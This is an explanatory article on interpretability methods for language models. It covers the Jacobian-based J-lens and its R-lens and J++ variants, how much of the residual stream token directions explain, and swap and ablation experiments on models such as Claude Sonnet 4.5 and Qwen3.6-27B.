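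### How the R-lens changes the backward pass

The R-lens is based on the idea that the J-lens's early-layer readouts are noisy because of how it computes derivatives. A backward pass from the last layer to layer 5 goes through every layer in between, so any distortion accumulates. The R-lens keeps the average over contexts and the final readout but changes the derivatives inside each layer.

The changes come from layerwise relevance propagation, a technique for explaining a network's output by dividing it among the parts that produced it. The technique starts with the output and passes shares of it backward, layer by layer, so that the total stays the same. Ordinary derivatives don't preserve this total, and the R-lens adjusts them in three places:

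1. **The normalisation.** Normalising a vector $x$ means dividing it by its typical size $r(x)$. If $x$ doubles, so does $r(x)$, and the result stays the same. The ordinary derivative in the direction of $x$ itself is therefore zero, as if the vector had no effect on the output. The R-lens treats $r$ as a constant, so the derivative in that direction gives back the normalised vector.
2. **The activation function.** Many MLPs use the function $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $z$ increases. At $z = -2$ the output is about −0.24 and the ordinary derivative is about −0.09. Multiplying that derivative by the input gives +0.18, which has the wrong sign. The R-lens treats $\sigma(z)$ as a constant and uses its value, 0.12, as the derivative. Multiplied by −2, this gives the correct output.
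3. **The gate.** These MLPs also multiply two quantities together. If they are 2 and 3, the output is 6. The ordinary derivatives are 3 and 2, and multiplying each by its own quantity and adding up gives 12, so the product counts twice. The R-lens halves both derivatives, which brings the total back to 6.

In all three cases, the adjusted derivative multiplied by the input reproduces what that part of the network computed. A small mismatch in one layer would have little effect, but the backward pass multiplies the effects of all the layers, so if each layer wrongly reduced an effect by 5%, only about 13% would remain after 40 layers. Golden's single-input matrices reproduce a model's output almost exactly for the same reason. He also holds the attention weights constant, whereas the R-lens leaves attention unchanged and averages over many texts.

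The model itself runs exactly as before, and the extra computation is negligible. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel MLPs, need further rules. The developers held constant the weights that decide which experts a token goes to. Some of these models have one expert that processes every token, and the developers multiplied its output by a constant, trying several values.

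The R-lens loses one advantage of the J-lens, which uses ordinary derivatives to describe how the output would change if a component became slightly stronger. At $z = -2$ that change is negative, but the R-lens gives a positive value. Its directions describe how much each component contributed to the output, so it takes separate interventions to show what the model would do if a component changed.

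### What the R-lens finds in early layers

Its developers tested it on two-step questions, multilingual prompts, passages that suggest an unnamed concept, misspellings and unfinished rhymes, similar to the sets Gurnee and colleagues used. For the two-step and multilingual prompts, they kept only those the model answered correctly. They checked whether the target was among the top ten tokens at each layer, then averaged the results over layers. Unlike the score in the previous section, this average is higher when a lens shows a concept at earlier layers or across more of them.

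The R-lens did better than the J-lens, both in the first half of the layers and overall, on every model except the smallest standard model and the smallest mixture-of-experts model, where it had no advantage. Its lead grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides matched pairs of the two lenses for eight models, so others can repeat the comparison.

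On individual prompts, the R-lens can show a concept many layers before the J-lens does. On the word "sushi", in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens gave "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens at layer 14. On "Jordan", in a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, the R-lens gave "basketball" at layer 4 and the J-lens at layer 20. The J-lens missed some concepts. On the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens put "against" first at layer 4, and the J-lens never showed it at that position. On "Verona", the R-lens put "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th place.

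The early readouts also contained far fewer meaningless tokens, and many of the other tokens were simple but sensible. For instance, the R-lens gave "fifth" after "fourth".

The developers conclude that early layers contain concepts that the model could put into words but that the J-lens fails to read. This goes slightly beyond what these examples show. At layer 2, the vector on "sushi" holds little more than the word itself. Since "sushi" and "Japan" often occur together, a matrix that summarises the later layers may turn one into the other even if the model has not yet retrieved "Japan". The result for "Jordan" is somewhat harder to explain this way, because the word is also the name of a country.

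An intervention provides better evidence. For 30 two-step questions, the developers removed the intermediate concept's token direction from the residual stream at the second-to-last position and sampled eight answers per question. On nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction lowered accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction. This held even when they changed only the first half of the layers, except on the two smaller mixture-of-experts models. So the early R-lens directions affect the answer. But removing the "Japan" direction could also damage information about sushi that the model has carried to that position, so the experiment doesn't show whether the direction already represents the country.

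The developers also trained linear probes to estimate how early a lens could succeed. Each probe distinguished ten items in a category, such as ten famous athletes, and the developers noted the first layer at which it was at least 99% accurate. The R-lens succeeded much closer to these layers than the J-lens did, and for landmarks it succeeded even earlier than the probe. This bound is crude, as the developers say, because a probe can tell Michael Jordan from nine other athletes by name before the model has retrieved anything about basketball.

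So at least some of the early noise comes from the J-lens, which may also produce some of the divisions between layers that Gurnee and colleagues describe. In Qwen3.6-27B, comparing token directions across layers gives four or five blocks with the J-lens but only two or three with the R-lens. This difference usually matters more than the few concepts the J-lens misses completely, because a concept in an early layer usually reappears later, where the J-lens finds it too. The R-lens is mainly useful for finding when a concept first appears.

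### The J++ lens

The R-lens changes how each Jacobian is computed but still gives every starting position the same weight. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives that spoil the average, which would also explain why GPT-2 improved so much without its first 32 positions. Their J++ lens works as follows:

1. Collect residual-stream vectors at a layer and group similar ones into clusters.
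2. Compute a separate average Jacobian for each cluster, using the backward pass of the R-lens.
3. Learn a weight for each cluster and add up the weighted Jacobians.
4. Apply the resulting matrix like that of the J-lens, and filter spurious tokens out of the readout.

If $J_{\ell,c}$ is the average Jacobian of cluster $c$, and the cluster contains $n_c$ of the $n$ positions, then the plain average and the J++ combination are

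$$J_\ell = \sum_c \frac{n_c}{n}\,J_{\ell,c} \qquad\text{and}\qquad J_\ell^{++} = \sum_c w_c\,J_{\ell,c}.$$

The learned weights $w_c$ mostly serve to discard clusters that give poor readouts. This can make a large difference even if those clusters are small. For example, if 5% of the positions have Jacobians 100 times as large as the rest, they make up about 84% of the average. Giving their cluster a weight of zero removes them from the average.

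The J++ lens still has one matrix per layer, so it can replace the J-lens in existing software. This also limits what clustering can achieve, because the lens applies the same matrix to every vector, including those from discarded clusters. Effects with opposite signs in two clusters still cancel if both clusters keep their weight.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that across their tests the J++ lens finds intermediate concepts more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens. They present this as an early, informal result. The three changes need separate tests, because the filter can raise a score without improving the matrix. If a target ranks 12th and the filter removes five tokens above it, the target moves to seventh and counts as a top-ten success. A fair comparison would apply the same filter to all three lenses. Filtering could also remove odd tokens that do mean something, like the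 underscores in the Eiffel Tower question.

### Whether learned weights bring back the tuned lens's problem

The J-lens avoids the tuned lens's bias toward the final answer because it isn't trained to match anything. The J++ lens reintroduces training, but with far fewer learned numbers. For a model 2,560 numbers wide, the tuned lens learns about 6.6 million numbers per layer and can in principle learn to translate "spider" into "8". The J++ lens learns one number per cluster. The rest of its matrix comes from the model's derivatives, so training can only select among translations that some cluster already provides.

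But even one number can change a readout. Suppose one cluster's Jacobian gives a vector a score of 3 for "spider" and 1 for "8", and another cluster's Jacobian gives the reverse. If the two Jacobians are combined with weights $w$ and $1-w$, the scores are $1+2w$ for "spider" and $3-2w$ for "8", so the readout is "spider" if $w$ is above one half and "8" if it is below.

So whether the old problem returns depends on the training target. Training the weights to match the model's next token would favour the second cluster, as the tuned lens's training does. Users of a lens want the first, which the weights would favour if they were trained to bring out known intermediate concepts. But the lens might then become good at the kinds of concepts used in training, such as countries and planets, and its scores on similar prompts would overstate how well it works elsewhere. The R-lens's developers varied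 a constant for some mixture-of-experts models, which raises the same concern on a smaller scale if they chose its value by how good the readouts looked.

Prompts of a different kind from those used to choose the weights would reveal this. A common set of tests would also make the lenses easier to compare, since studies so far have used different models and measures, from the rank of "Paris" to the median rank of GPT-2's next token. The blog post *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) points to WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for this family of lenses whose description lists the tasks a good lens should handle. A useful benchmark for the J++ lens would include prompts where the right readout differs from the model's next token, because only those can show whether the lens's weights have begun to favour the answer.

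## How much of an internal state the token directions describe

Every version of the lens ranks the whole vocabulary for any vector, so a readout always has a top entry, even if the vector holds nothing the model could put into words. A ranking therefore cannot show how much of a vector the token directions account for. Researchers measure that by rebuilding the vector from those directions as closely as possible and checking how much is missing.

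Without further rules, weighted sums of token directions can usually produce any vector in the residual stream, and in infinitely many ways. Gemma 4 E4B, for example, has 262,144 tokens and only 2,560 dimensions, or about 100 token directions per dimension, and a set that large typically spans the whole space. Suppose a two-dimensional model has the directions (1, 0) for "spider", (0, 1) for "eight" and (0.6, 0.8) for "web". The vector (1.6, 0.8) equals "spider" plus "web", but it also equals 1.6 times "spider" plus 0.8 times "eight", so arithmetic alone can't determine which of the three concepts the vector contains.

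### The J-space

Gurnee and colleagues get around this by limiting how many token directions a description may use. If $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are the J-lens's token directions at some layer, the J-space for a limit $k$ is

$$\mathcal{J}_k = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i v_i \;:\; c_i \ge 0,\ \text{at most } k \text{ of the } c_i \text{ non-zero}\Big\}.$$

They usually set $k$ to 25 or less. A vector's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to the vector, and its non-J-space component is the vector minus that point.

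In the two-dimensional example with $k=1$, the J-space is three rays from the origin, one per token. With $k=2$, it is the wedges between pairs of rays, which together fill the quadrant where both coordinates are positive. The vector (−1, 0) is outside the J-space for any $k$, because the weights cannot be negative. In more dimensions the wedges become cones, one for each choice of $k$ tokens, and the J-space is the union of these cones.

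Despite its name, the J-space is not a vector space. If two vectors in it each need 25 different directions, their sum will usually need 50 and so fall outside it. Several readers missed this at first, according to *A global workspace in language models*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One commenter there pointed out that the token directions span the whole residual stream, and that it would have been more surprising if they spanned less. The J-space is therefore not a separate compartment of the model. The formal definition in Gurnee and colleagues' appendix adds to the confusion, because its formula uses spans, which allow negative weights, while the surrounding text specifies non-negative ones.

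### Rebuilding a vector from a few tokens

To find the exact nearest point, one would have to try every set of 25 tokens, and a vocabulary of 250,000 has about $10^{110}$ of these. Gurnee and colleagues instead approximate it with gradient pursuit, which adds one direction at a time:

1. Compute the inner product of every token direction with the vector, and select the direction with the highest one.
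2. Give that direction the weight that brings it closest to the vector, and subtract the result to get a remainder.
3. Select the direction with the highest inner product with the remainder, and adjust the weights of all selected directions together so as to reduce the error, keeping them non-negative.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are $k$ directions.

The resulting sparse decomposition can differ a good deal from a list of the highest-scoring tokens. Suppose the directions are (1, 0, 0) for "spider", (0.96, 0, 0.28) for "spiders" and (0, 1, 0) for "legs", and the vector is (3, 2, 0). The scores are 3, 2.88 and 2, so the top two tokens are "spider" and "spiders". Gradient pursuit also selects "spider" first, with a weight of 3. The remainder is (0, 2, 0), whose inner product with "spiders" is zero, so the algorithm selects "legs" next, with a weight of 2.

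The share of variance explained measures how good such a description is. For a single vector $h$ with remainder $r$, it is

$$1 - \frac{\|r\|^2}{\|h\|^2}.$$

"Spider" and "legs" explain all of the vector in the example. "Spider" and "spiders" explain only 9/13 of it, or 69%, because neither has any component in the direction of "legs".

The two methods also disagree on real models. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* found that gradient pursuit selected substantially different tokens from the top eight in the readout. Two results based on the top-eight lists disappeared when remeasured with gradient pursuit. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses both methods on the same direction and also reports the lowest-scoring tokens, which show what the direction points away from. A sum with non-negative weights cannot express this.

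Gradient pursuit can select $k$ tokens for almost any vector, including noise. In the looped-transformer study, a token therefore counted as present only if its weight exceeded 5% of the vector's length. For a prompt about the largest land animal, related but unspoken words such as "mammal" and "vegetation" were absent by this test from the first 20 of the 64 layers of Qwen3.6-27B, which the selection of tokens alone would not have shown.

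### How many directions are active

Adding any direction, even a random one, improves the fit a little. In a space of 2,560 dimensions, the best match among 262,144 random directions explains about 0.8% of a vector by chance, and the best 25 together explain roughly 15%. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran the same decomposition with an equally large set of random directions. They counted a vector's token directions as active until the next one improved the fit by less than a random one would.

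By this measure, almost no directions are active in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. The median then rises to about 25 and stays there through the middle band, though the number varies with the context. At five layers in that band, the researchers measured how much more variance the median number of directions explained than random directions did. The excess was never more than 10%.

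Two related measurements gave similarly small shares. To get a vector for a concept, the researchers recorded the residual stream after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The best 16 token directions explained a median of 6 to 7% of such a vector. The researchers also made vectors for the unstated links in two-step questions by averaging over prompts that imply the same link, and 25 token directions explained about 10 to 15% of these. Neither measurement subtracted the share explained by a random control, so the results are not directly comparable with the 10% figure.

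The choice of 25 is specific to these models and this control. In the looped model Ouro, the variance explained was still rising at 50 directions, but the researchers judged that the extra directions no longer added content. The random control therefore matters more than the shape of the curve.

Twenty-five active directions also represent fewer than 25 separate concepts. Qwen3.6-27B's decompositions for a riddle about Italy included directions for both the English and the Chinese word for the country. Gurnee and colleagues found the same overlap on a larger scale when they gave Sonnet 4.5 lists of 80 words and read the J-lens at each comma. After the single word "shark", the readout already contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". When all the words belonged to one category, within the first few items nearly every word on the list had appeared among the top 25 tokens at some layer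 of the middle band, including words the model had not yet read. The model seems to represent a category by activating many of its members' directions at once.

When the words in the list were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any comma, and one or two at any single layer. As the list grew, older words dropped out and the number stayed flat. If the list changed from animals to colours, the colours replaced the animals within a few words.

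The limit also depends on the task. When the model was told to think about two kinds of thing while copying a sentence, both appeared at the same token about as often as they would if they were independent. But when one of the two was the answer to an arithmetic problem, they rarely appeared together. When one was present, the other was present 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control that paired readouts from separate prompts. The J-space's capacity is therefore better described as a few topics, or one topic and its many associated words, than as 25 slots.

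### Comparison with sparse-autoencoder features

All these measurements start from the vocabulary, so they treat the rest of the vector as a remainder and don't show what it contains. To examine that remainder, Gurnee and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. These are networks that learn to rewrite each internal vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary that they build without using the model's vocabulary.

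For each feature, the researchers multiplied its direction by the J-lens to get a score for every token, then calculated the excess kurtosis of the scores, which measures how far a few extreme scores stand out from the rest. A high value means that the feature points mainly along a small number of token directions. Output features, which just make the model write a certain word next, also have high values, so the researchers set them aside. They counted a feature as an output feature if the actual next token was among the feature's top ten tokens in more than 10% of the cases where the feature was most active.

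After this exclusion, the share of features that passed a kurtosis baseline began to rise at the start of the middle band and peaked at about 15% of the dictionary. These features were also more strongly active than average when they appeared, but they appeared less often in the second half of the band.

One of the clearest examples is a feature with a kurtosis of 20.9, higher than 99.9% of features. Its top tokens include "limits", "Limit", "lím" and "limit", the same idea in several spellings and languages. The feature is active on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", where the model is not about to write "limit". Most features look different. One is active on the loop variable in a program that counts down, another on the first digit of a page range in a citation, and a third on section headers in academic papers. These three have a kurtosis between 0.3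 and 0.5, and their top tokens are unrelated to what they respond to.

The 15% figure is approximate. Sparse autoencoders divide a model's vectors imperfectly, and one feature may mix parts inside and outside the J-space. The kurtosis test is also stricter than the definition of the J-space. For example, if token directions were otherwise random, a feature made of 25 of them in equal parts would lie exactly in the J-space, but its kurtosis would be only about 1 in a model the size of Gemma 4 E4B.

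*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* predicts that sparse autoencoders would capture more of the important concepts than the J-lens, but also many more unimportant ones, with more noise. The J-lens at least selects for concepts that the model can put into words.

### Whether a small share of variance means little importance

These figures alone don't show that the J-lens describes only a minor part of what the model does. The part of the internal state outside the J-space includes features for loop variables and page numbers, which are not noise. One LessWrong commenter was therefore wrong to read the J-space's share of 6 to 7% as a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1 to 15.

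Variance measures a component's size, and a large component may have little effect on a given answer. Suppose a vector is (10, 1) and the later layers use only the second coordinate to choose the answer. That coordinate makes up about 1% of the squared length but fully determines the answer. The explainer *J-Space* (2026) also points out that the 10% is not a share of the model's dimensions and can't be converted into an amount of information.

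Amplification by the next layer could give a small component large effects. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in the middle band, the next layer's MLP amplifies token directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. Their interventions on the two components, described in the next section, confirm that the small one has most of the effect on certain tasks. Anthropic reports that the model can still produce fluent, grammatical text and recall simple facts without the small component.

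### Whether the rest is without concepts

The part of an internal state outside the J-space can include concepts as well as bookkeeping. Gurnee and colleagues describe features like the one for page ranges as encoding no nameable concept, but "the first digit of a page range" is a name that is longer than one token.

The tokenizer partly determines which directions lie in the J-space. If a model represents "black hole" by a direction that no small set of its token directions can approximate, that direction lies mostly outside the J-space. Adding "black hole" to the vocabulary, with this direction as its token direction, would put it inside without changing the model. The formal definition allows this, since a larger vocabulary gives a larger J-space.

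The averaging in the J-lens excludes other concepts. One can write the average Jacobian as a sum over pairs of perpendicular directions,

$$J = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top},$$

where a change along $v_i$ in the middle layer moves the final vector along $u_i$, on average, by an amount $\sigma_i$. If $w_t$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $t$, Ostrow and colleagues show that the token's direction in the middle layer is

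$$J^{\top} w_t = \sum_i \sigma_i\, (u_i \cdot w_t)\, v_i.$$

Each token direction is thus a mixture of the $v_i$, with the most weight on those whose effects remain after averaging. If a concept's effects are strong but differ between contexts, its $\sigma_i$ is small, and a few token directions will reconstruct it badly even if it has a one-word name.

Gurnee and colleagues found a concept of roughly this kind. They built a probe for the past tense and removed its J-space component. Sentences in the past tense still raised the probe's value by six standard deviations, while the word "past" remained far down the J-lens's ranking. The model had represented the tense almost entirely outside the J-space, even though "past" is a single token.

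Viswanath tests this more directly in *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't*. He made vectors for concepts such as "secrecy" and "elephants" in the open model Llama-3.3-70B, split each into a J-space part and a remainder, and added the parts separately to the model's internal vectors. When the remainder was added and the model was asked what the added concept was, it never named it. A natural-language autoencoder, which learns to describe a vector in words from which the vector can be rebuilt, named the concept from the remainder almost every time. The autoencoder gave no false positives in four controls, including one with random vectors and one with nothing added.

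These additions show that a remainder can still identify its concept. Because they were artificial, they don't show how often a model's own computation leaves a concept like "elephants" outside the J-space. Viswanath also varied the setting that determines how much of a vector counts as inside the J-space. The model's ability to report the concept changed smoothly with this setting, so at least in this experiment, the edge of the J-space was the experimenter's choice rather than a boundary in the model.

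## Whether the model computes with the directions that the lens finds

A readout alone cannot show whether the model computes with a token direction, so Gurnee and colleagues changed vectors along these directions in two ways. An ablation removes a vector's component along a direction, while a swap exchanges its components along two directions, such as those for "spider" and "ant".

### How a swap works

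Let $v_s$ be the token direction for "spider", $v_t$ the one for "ant", and $V$ the matrix with these two vectors as its columns. The swap turns a residual-stream vector $h$ into

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c), \qquad c = V^{\dagger}h,$$

where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$ and $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. The pseudoinverse finds the amounts of "spider" and "ant" that together come closest to $h$. The formula takes these amounts out and puts them back the other way round. Everything in $h$ at right angles to both directions stays the same.

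Suppose the directions are (1, 0, 0) for "spider" and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "ant", and the vector is (3.6, 0.8, 2). It contains 3 units of "spider", 1 unit of "ant" and a remainder of (0, 0, 2), so $c$ is (3, 1). After the swap it contains 1 unit of "spider" and 3 of "ant", which gives (2.8, 2.4, 2). The inner product with "spider" would have given 3.6 instead of 3, because it doesn't correct for the overlap between the two directions as the pseudoinverse does.

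In the spider example, Gurnee and colleagues made this swap at every token position over a range of layers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer changed from "8" to "6". If the two directions represent only the animals, the later layers must have retrieved the number of legs an ant has.

Swaps can also change plans and decisions. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model planned to rhyme with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the model ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the planned rhyme had also influenced the word before it. When the model had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, swapping the English directions "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed its Chinese answer from "big" to "long".

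Another prompt gave the model a history of choices ending in A and said that the latest outcome had made the model either happy or sad. The model then had to repeat the choice or switch to B. The readouts contained "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one, and swapping the directions for these two words reversed the choice in both versions. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, found this case particularly convincing because the directions were active at a full stop, several steps before the answer, and he could think of no good alternative explanation.

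### How often swaps succeed

Gurnee and colleagues ran a systematic test on 50 two-step questions with known intermediate concepts. They replaced each intermediate concept with a random one from the same category, and counted a success only if the model's top choice became the answer that matched the replacement. This happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are far above chance, since a word picked at random from the whole vocabulary would almost never be the matching answer.

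Swaps along logit-lens and tuned-lens directions succeeded substantially less often than swaps along J-lens directions on all three models. On two-step questions, ablating the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept also changed the output distribution about twice as much, in KL divergence, as ablating the direction from either of the other lenses.

### Effects that follow from the definition

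The J-lens finds directions by their average effect on what the model writes, so strengthening the "rugby" direction makes the model more likely to write "rugby" almost by definition. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this. They asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, and when they replaced the "soccer" direction with the "rugby" direction, the model named rugby instead. They repeated the test with 14 categories, including countries and animals. This test is mainly a check that the lens does what its designers intended.

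More surprisingly, the effect can be delayed. In a further experiment, the researchers told the model that they might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it detected. They added the "lightning" direction to the vectors at the user's message. The model did not write "lightning" until the point in its reply where it named the thought. Across 100 concepts, it named the added one in most trials. The direction therefore makes the word available for a later report without forcing the model to write it immediately.

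The definition explains even less of the spider result, where the swap made "6" the top-ranked token. The lens measures the "ant" direction's effect on the word "ant", and averaging over ordinary text should remove most of any effect on "6".

### Whether the direction already contains the answer

The "spider" direction might still point slightly towards "8", and the "ant" direction slightly towards "6". The swap would then insert some of the new answer directly, without the model looking it up.

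If this were so, swapping the animals would be a weaker way of swapping the answers, and both swaps should work at the same depth. Gurnee and colleagues tried each swap over different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. The model therefore used the intermediate concept before it had computed the answer.

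Nanda considers a related possibility, that the model represents both France and Paris with one general direction for Frenchness and adds a direction for "country" or "capital city" depending on the question. It could then find the Frenchness and the need for a capital in parallel, without first identifying the country. If so, swapping the intermediate (France) should work about as well as swapping the answer (Paris), because both swaps would replace the same Frenchness. In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediates worked significantly better, which counts against this explanation.

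On the open model Qwen3.6-27B, however, Nanda's team found that swapping the answers always worked better than swapping the intermediates on factual two-step questions. Nanda suspects that the questions the model could answer were too easy and involved pairs like France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. The team reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and misspellings but not on poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because of a mistake or because the model is weaker. The difference in depth is therefore good evidence about Sonnet 4.5, but it may not hold for smaller models.

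More direct evidence comes from the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which Sonnet 4.5 solves with 21 and 42 as intermediate results. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced 42 with 63, the model's top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, it became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. If the "63" direction simply contained an answer, both swaps would have produced the same one. When they replaced "doubled" with "tripled", the model answered 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

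Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to take place outside the token directions. These results come from a single problem, but they are hard to explain unless the later layers calculate with the number they receive.

### Whether other directions would work as well

Even if the model uses the token directions, it might use other directions for the same concept just as much. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues took the concept vectors from the previous section, which they had made without the J-lens, and split each into its J-space part, with its 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They then repeated the test in which the model thinks of an item and names it, and counted a success if the new item was among the model's top five outputs:

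| What they swapped | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| J-lens token directions | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

The researchers scaled every change to the same size, which favours the J-space part. A part with 6.5% of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so the scaling enlarges it much more than the remainder. The table therefore shows the effects of equally large changes, not how much each part contributes in a normal run. But scaling cannot explain the whole difference. In the experiment with implanted thoughts, the remainder produced few reports even when the researchers added it several times as strongly as the J-space part.

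The J-lens should also be best suited to the task of reporting a concept, so two-step reasoning is a more informative test. For 90 questions, Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for unstated links, described in the previous section, in the same way. Swapping the J-space parts of these vectors changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, about the same as the 60% for swapping the token directions themselves. Swapping the remainders also had a substantial effect, changing the answer as intended in 28% of trials.

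The remainder might work by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. The researchers tested this by swapping the remainder while holding the concept's J-space coordinates at their values from an unmodified run. The success rate fell from 28% to 6%, and in the naming experiment it fell from 5% to zero. Most of the remainder's effect on these answers therefore passes through the J-space.

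But this procedure creates a conflict between the J-space part and the remainder. If the original concept is China and the new one is France, holding the coordinates fixed keeps China in the J-space while the remainder represents France. The 6% result shows that the J-space part usually determines the answer when the two disagree, but not what the remainder could do if the J-space contained neither country.

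### Tasks that don't use the directions

A direction can strongly affect one task and have no effect on another, even when it appears in the readouts of both. In the earlier example of the Spanish passage, a swap to "French" changed the language that the model named but not the one it wrote in. That example comes from a test on eight passages, in which the model also had to detect whether a passage switched languages partway through and answer questions that depend on the language.

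After the swap, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, and the franc instead of the peseta when asked for the currency before the euro. But it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish. The language's name appeared in the readouts about equally often in all four tasks, so the readouts alone didn't show which tasks depended on it.

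Gurnee and colleagues made this swap only at the tokens of the question, so the model could still have taken the language from the passage when it continued the text. *JLence* gives another reason for caution, since a similar swap changed the continuation to French as well in three of its four open models.

A test on line lengths avoids the first problem because the researchers made the swap at every position. They gave the model passages with lines of roughly equal length, so that it had to keep track of the number of characters to break the next line in the right place. The swap exchanged every number in the forties for the corresponding one in the sixties. On one passage, the results were:

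| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| State the line length | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
| Continue the passage | Line break at about the right column | Same line break |

The same pattern appeared in eleven passages. When the model only had to continue the text, number tokens were almost absent from the readouts, so the swap could hardly have had an effect. The model must have represented the length in some other form, and it used the number directions only when asked for a number. Similarly, the model correctly continued a sentence with an adjective while "adjective" was missing from the readouts, and the word appeared when the model was asked for the part of speech.

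The function of a direction can also depend on the layer. In one experiment, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implied France without naming it. The model had to name either the country in the sentence or a different one. Gurnee and colleagues removed the direction for the implied concept in 63 such prompts:

- Removing it in layers 38 to 54 barely affected the model's ability to name the concept, but made it about five times as likely to name the concept when it was supposed to avoid it.
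- Removing it in layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to name the concept under either instruction.

The early direction seems to help the model suppress "France", while the late one helps it write the word. Removing an equal amount of the direction for another concept in the same category increased mistakes much less.

### One concept in many questions

If a token direction represents a concept in a general form, the same swap should work whatever the question asks about that concept. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "France" direction for the "China" direction in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia.

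They then tested four categories, each with four concepts and four kinds of question. This gave 12 possible swaps for each kind of question in a category, and 192 in all. The model gave the right new answer in 76 of them. Doubling the size of the change raised this to 101, which suggests that many of the failed swaps had moved the vector in the right direction but not far enough.

The success rate differed greatly between categories. Swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, while swaps between number words succeeded in 0 of 48. The other 34 successes came from months and animals, mostly months. When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the correct answer for the original concept, and the new answer often appeared lower in the model's ranking.

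The best predictor of a swap's success was how closely the original vector aligned with the source concept's direction. This follows from the formula, since swapping 3 units of one concept with none of the other changes the vector a lot, while swapping 0.1 units with none changes it very little. Alignment was highest for countries and lowest for number words. The model may process small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that the J-lens misses, as can also happen with concepts that have no single-token name.

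The problem can't simply be that these are numbers, since the same kind of swap worked on 21 and 42 in the arithmetic example. The model had computed those two numbers, whereas the number words in these questions were in the prompt, like the 4 and the 17 that could not be swapped. This difference can't be the full explanation, though, because the countries were also in the prompts.

### Removing the strongest directions

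Swaps test one concept at a time. To see which abilities depend on the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active token directions at every position. They did not remove directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would not delete the answer. They ran the ablation at three strengths, which differed in how many layers it covered.

Sonnet 4.5 normally answered nearly all two-step questions correctly, but the heaviest ablation reduced its accuracy to almost zero. On ordinary text, the same procedure disturbed most next-token predictions much less. The predictions it did disturb tended to depend on something the model had inferred from the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The ablated model's continuations were still plausible, but they no longer reflected that inference.

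The researchers also tested 14 tasks. Even the heaviest ablation had almost no effect on answering multiple-choice exam questions, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, finding the odd one out, or copying an answer from a passage. Performance fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 on translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets, trivia questions and decoding a simple cipher. On school mathematics problems, the model did much better when it could write out its working, because it could read intermediate results back from its own text and had less to store internally.

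Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space is necessary for flexible reasoning but not for automatic processing. The results fit this conclusion only roughly. The ablation hurt performance on trivia questions, which need recall more than reasoning, but not on multiple-choice exam questions that test knowledge. Most of the unaffected tasks need only a letter, a label or a copied phrase as an answer, while most of the affected ones require the model to produce new words. The ablation spares only likely next tokens, so it could remove a word that the model is preparing to write a few tokens later. Some of the drop in performance may therefore come from difficulty writing the answer rather than working it out.

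The authors say they cannot predict whether a new task will need the J-space. The explainer *J-Space* adds that stronger ablations, or ablations in later layers, can also make the text incoherent, and calls the selectivity substantial but not absolute.

### The global workspace interpretation

Gurnee and colleagues interpret these results through global workspace theory, the neuroscientific theory that inspired their name for the middle band of layers. The theory holds that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace that all the brain's specialised processors can read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a similar role in a language model, because the model can report its contents, change them on instruction, reason with them, and use them for many different questions, while much routine processing doesn't use them.

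An experiment on attention heads also supports the comparison. Some heads are especially good at copying token directions from one position to another. When the researchers switched off the top 1% of these heads, the model reported an implanted concept in 9% of trials instead of 54%. Switching off random heads in the same layers did not reduce the rate.

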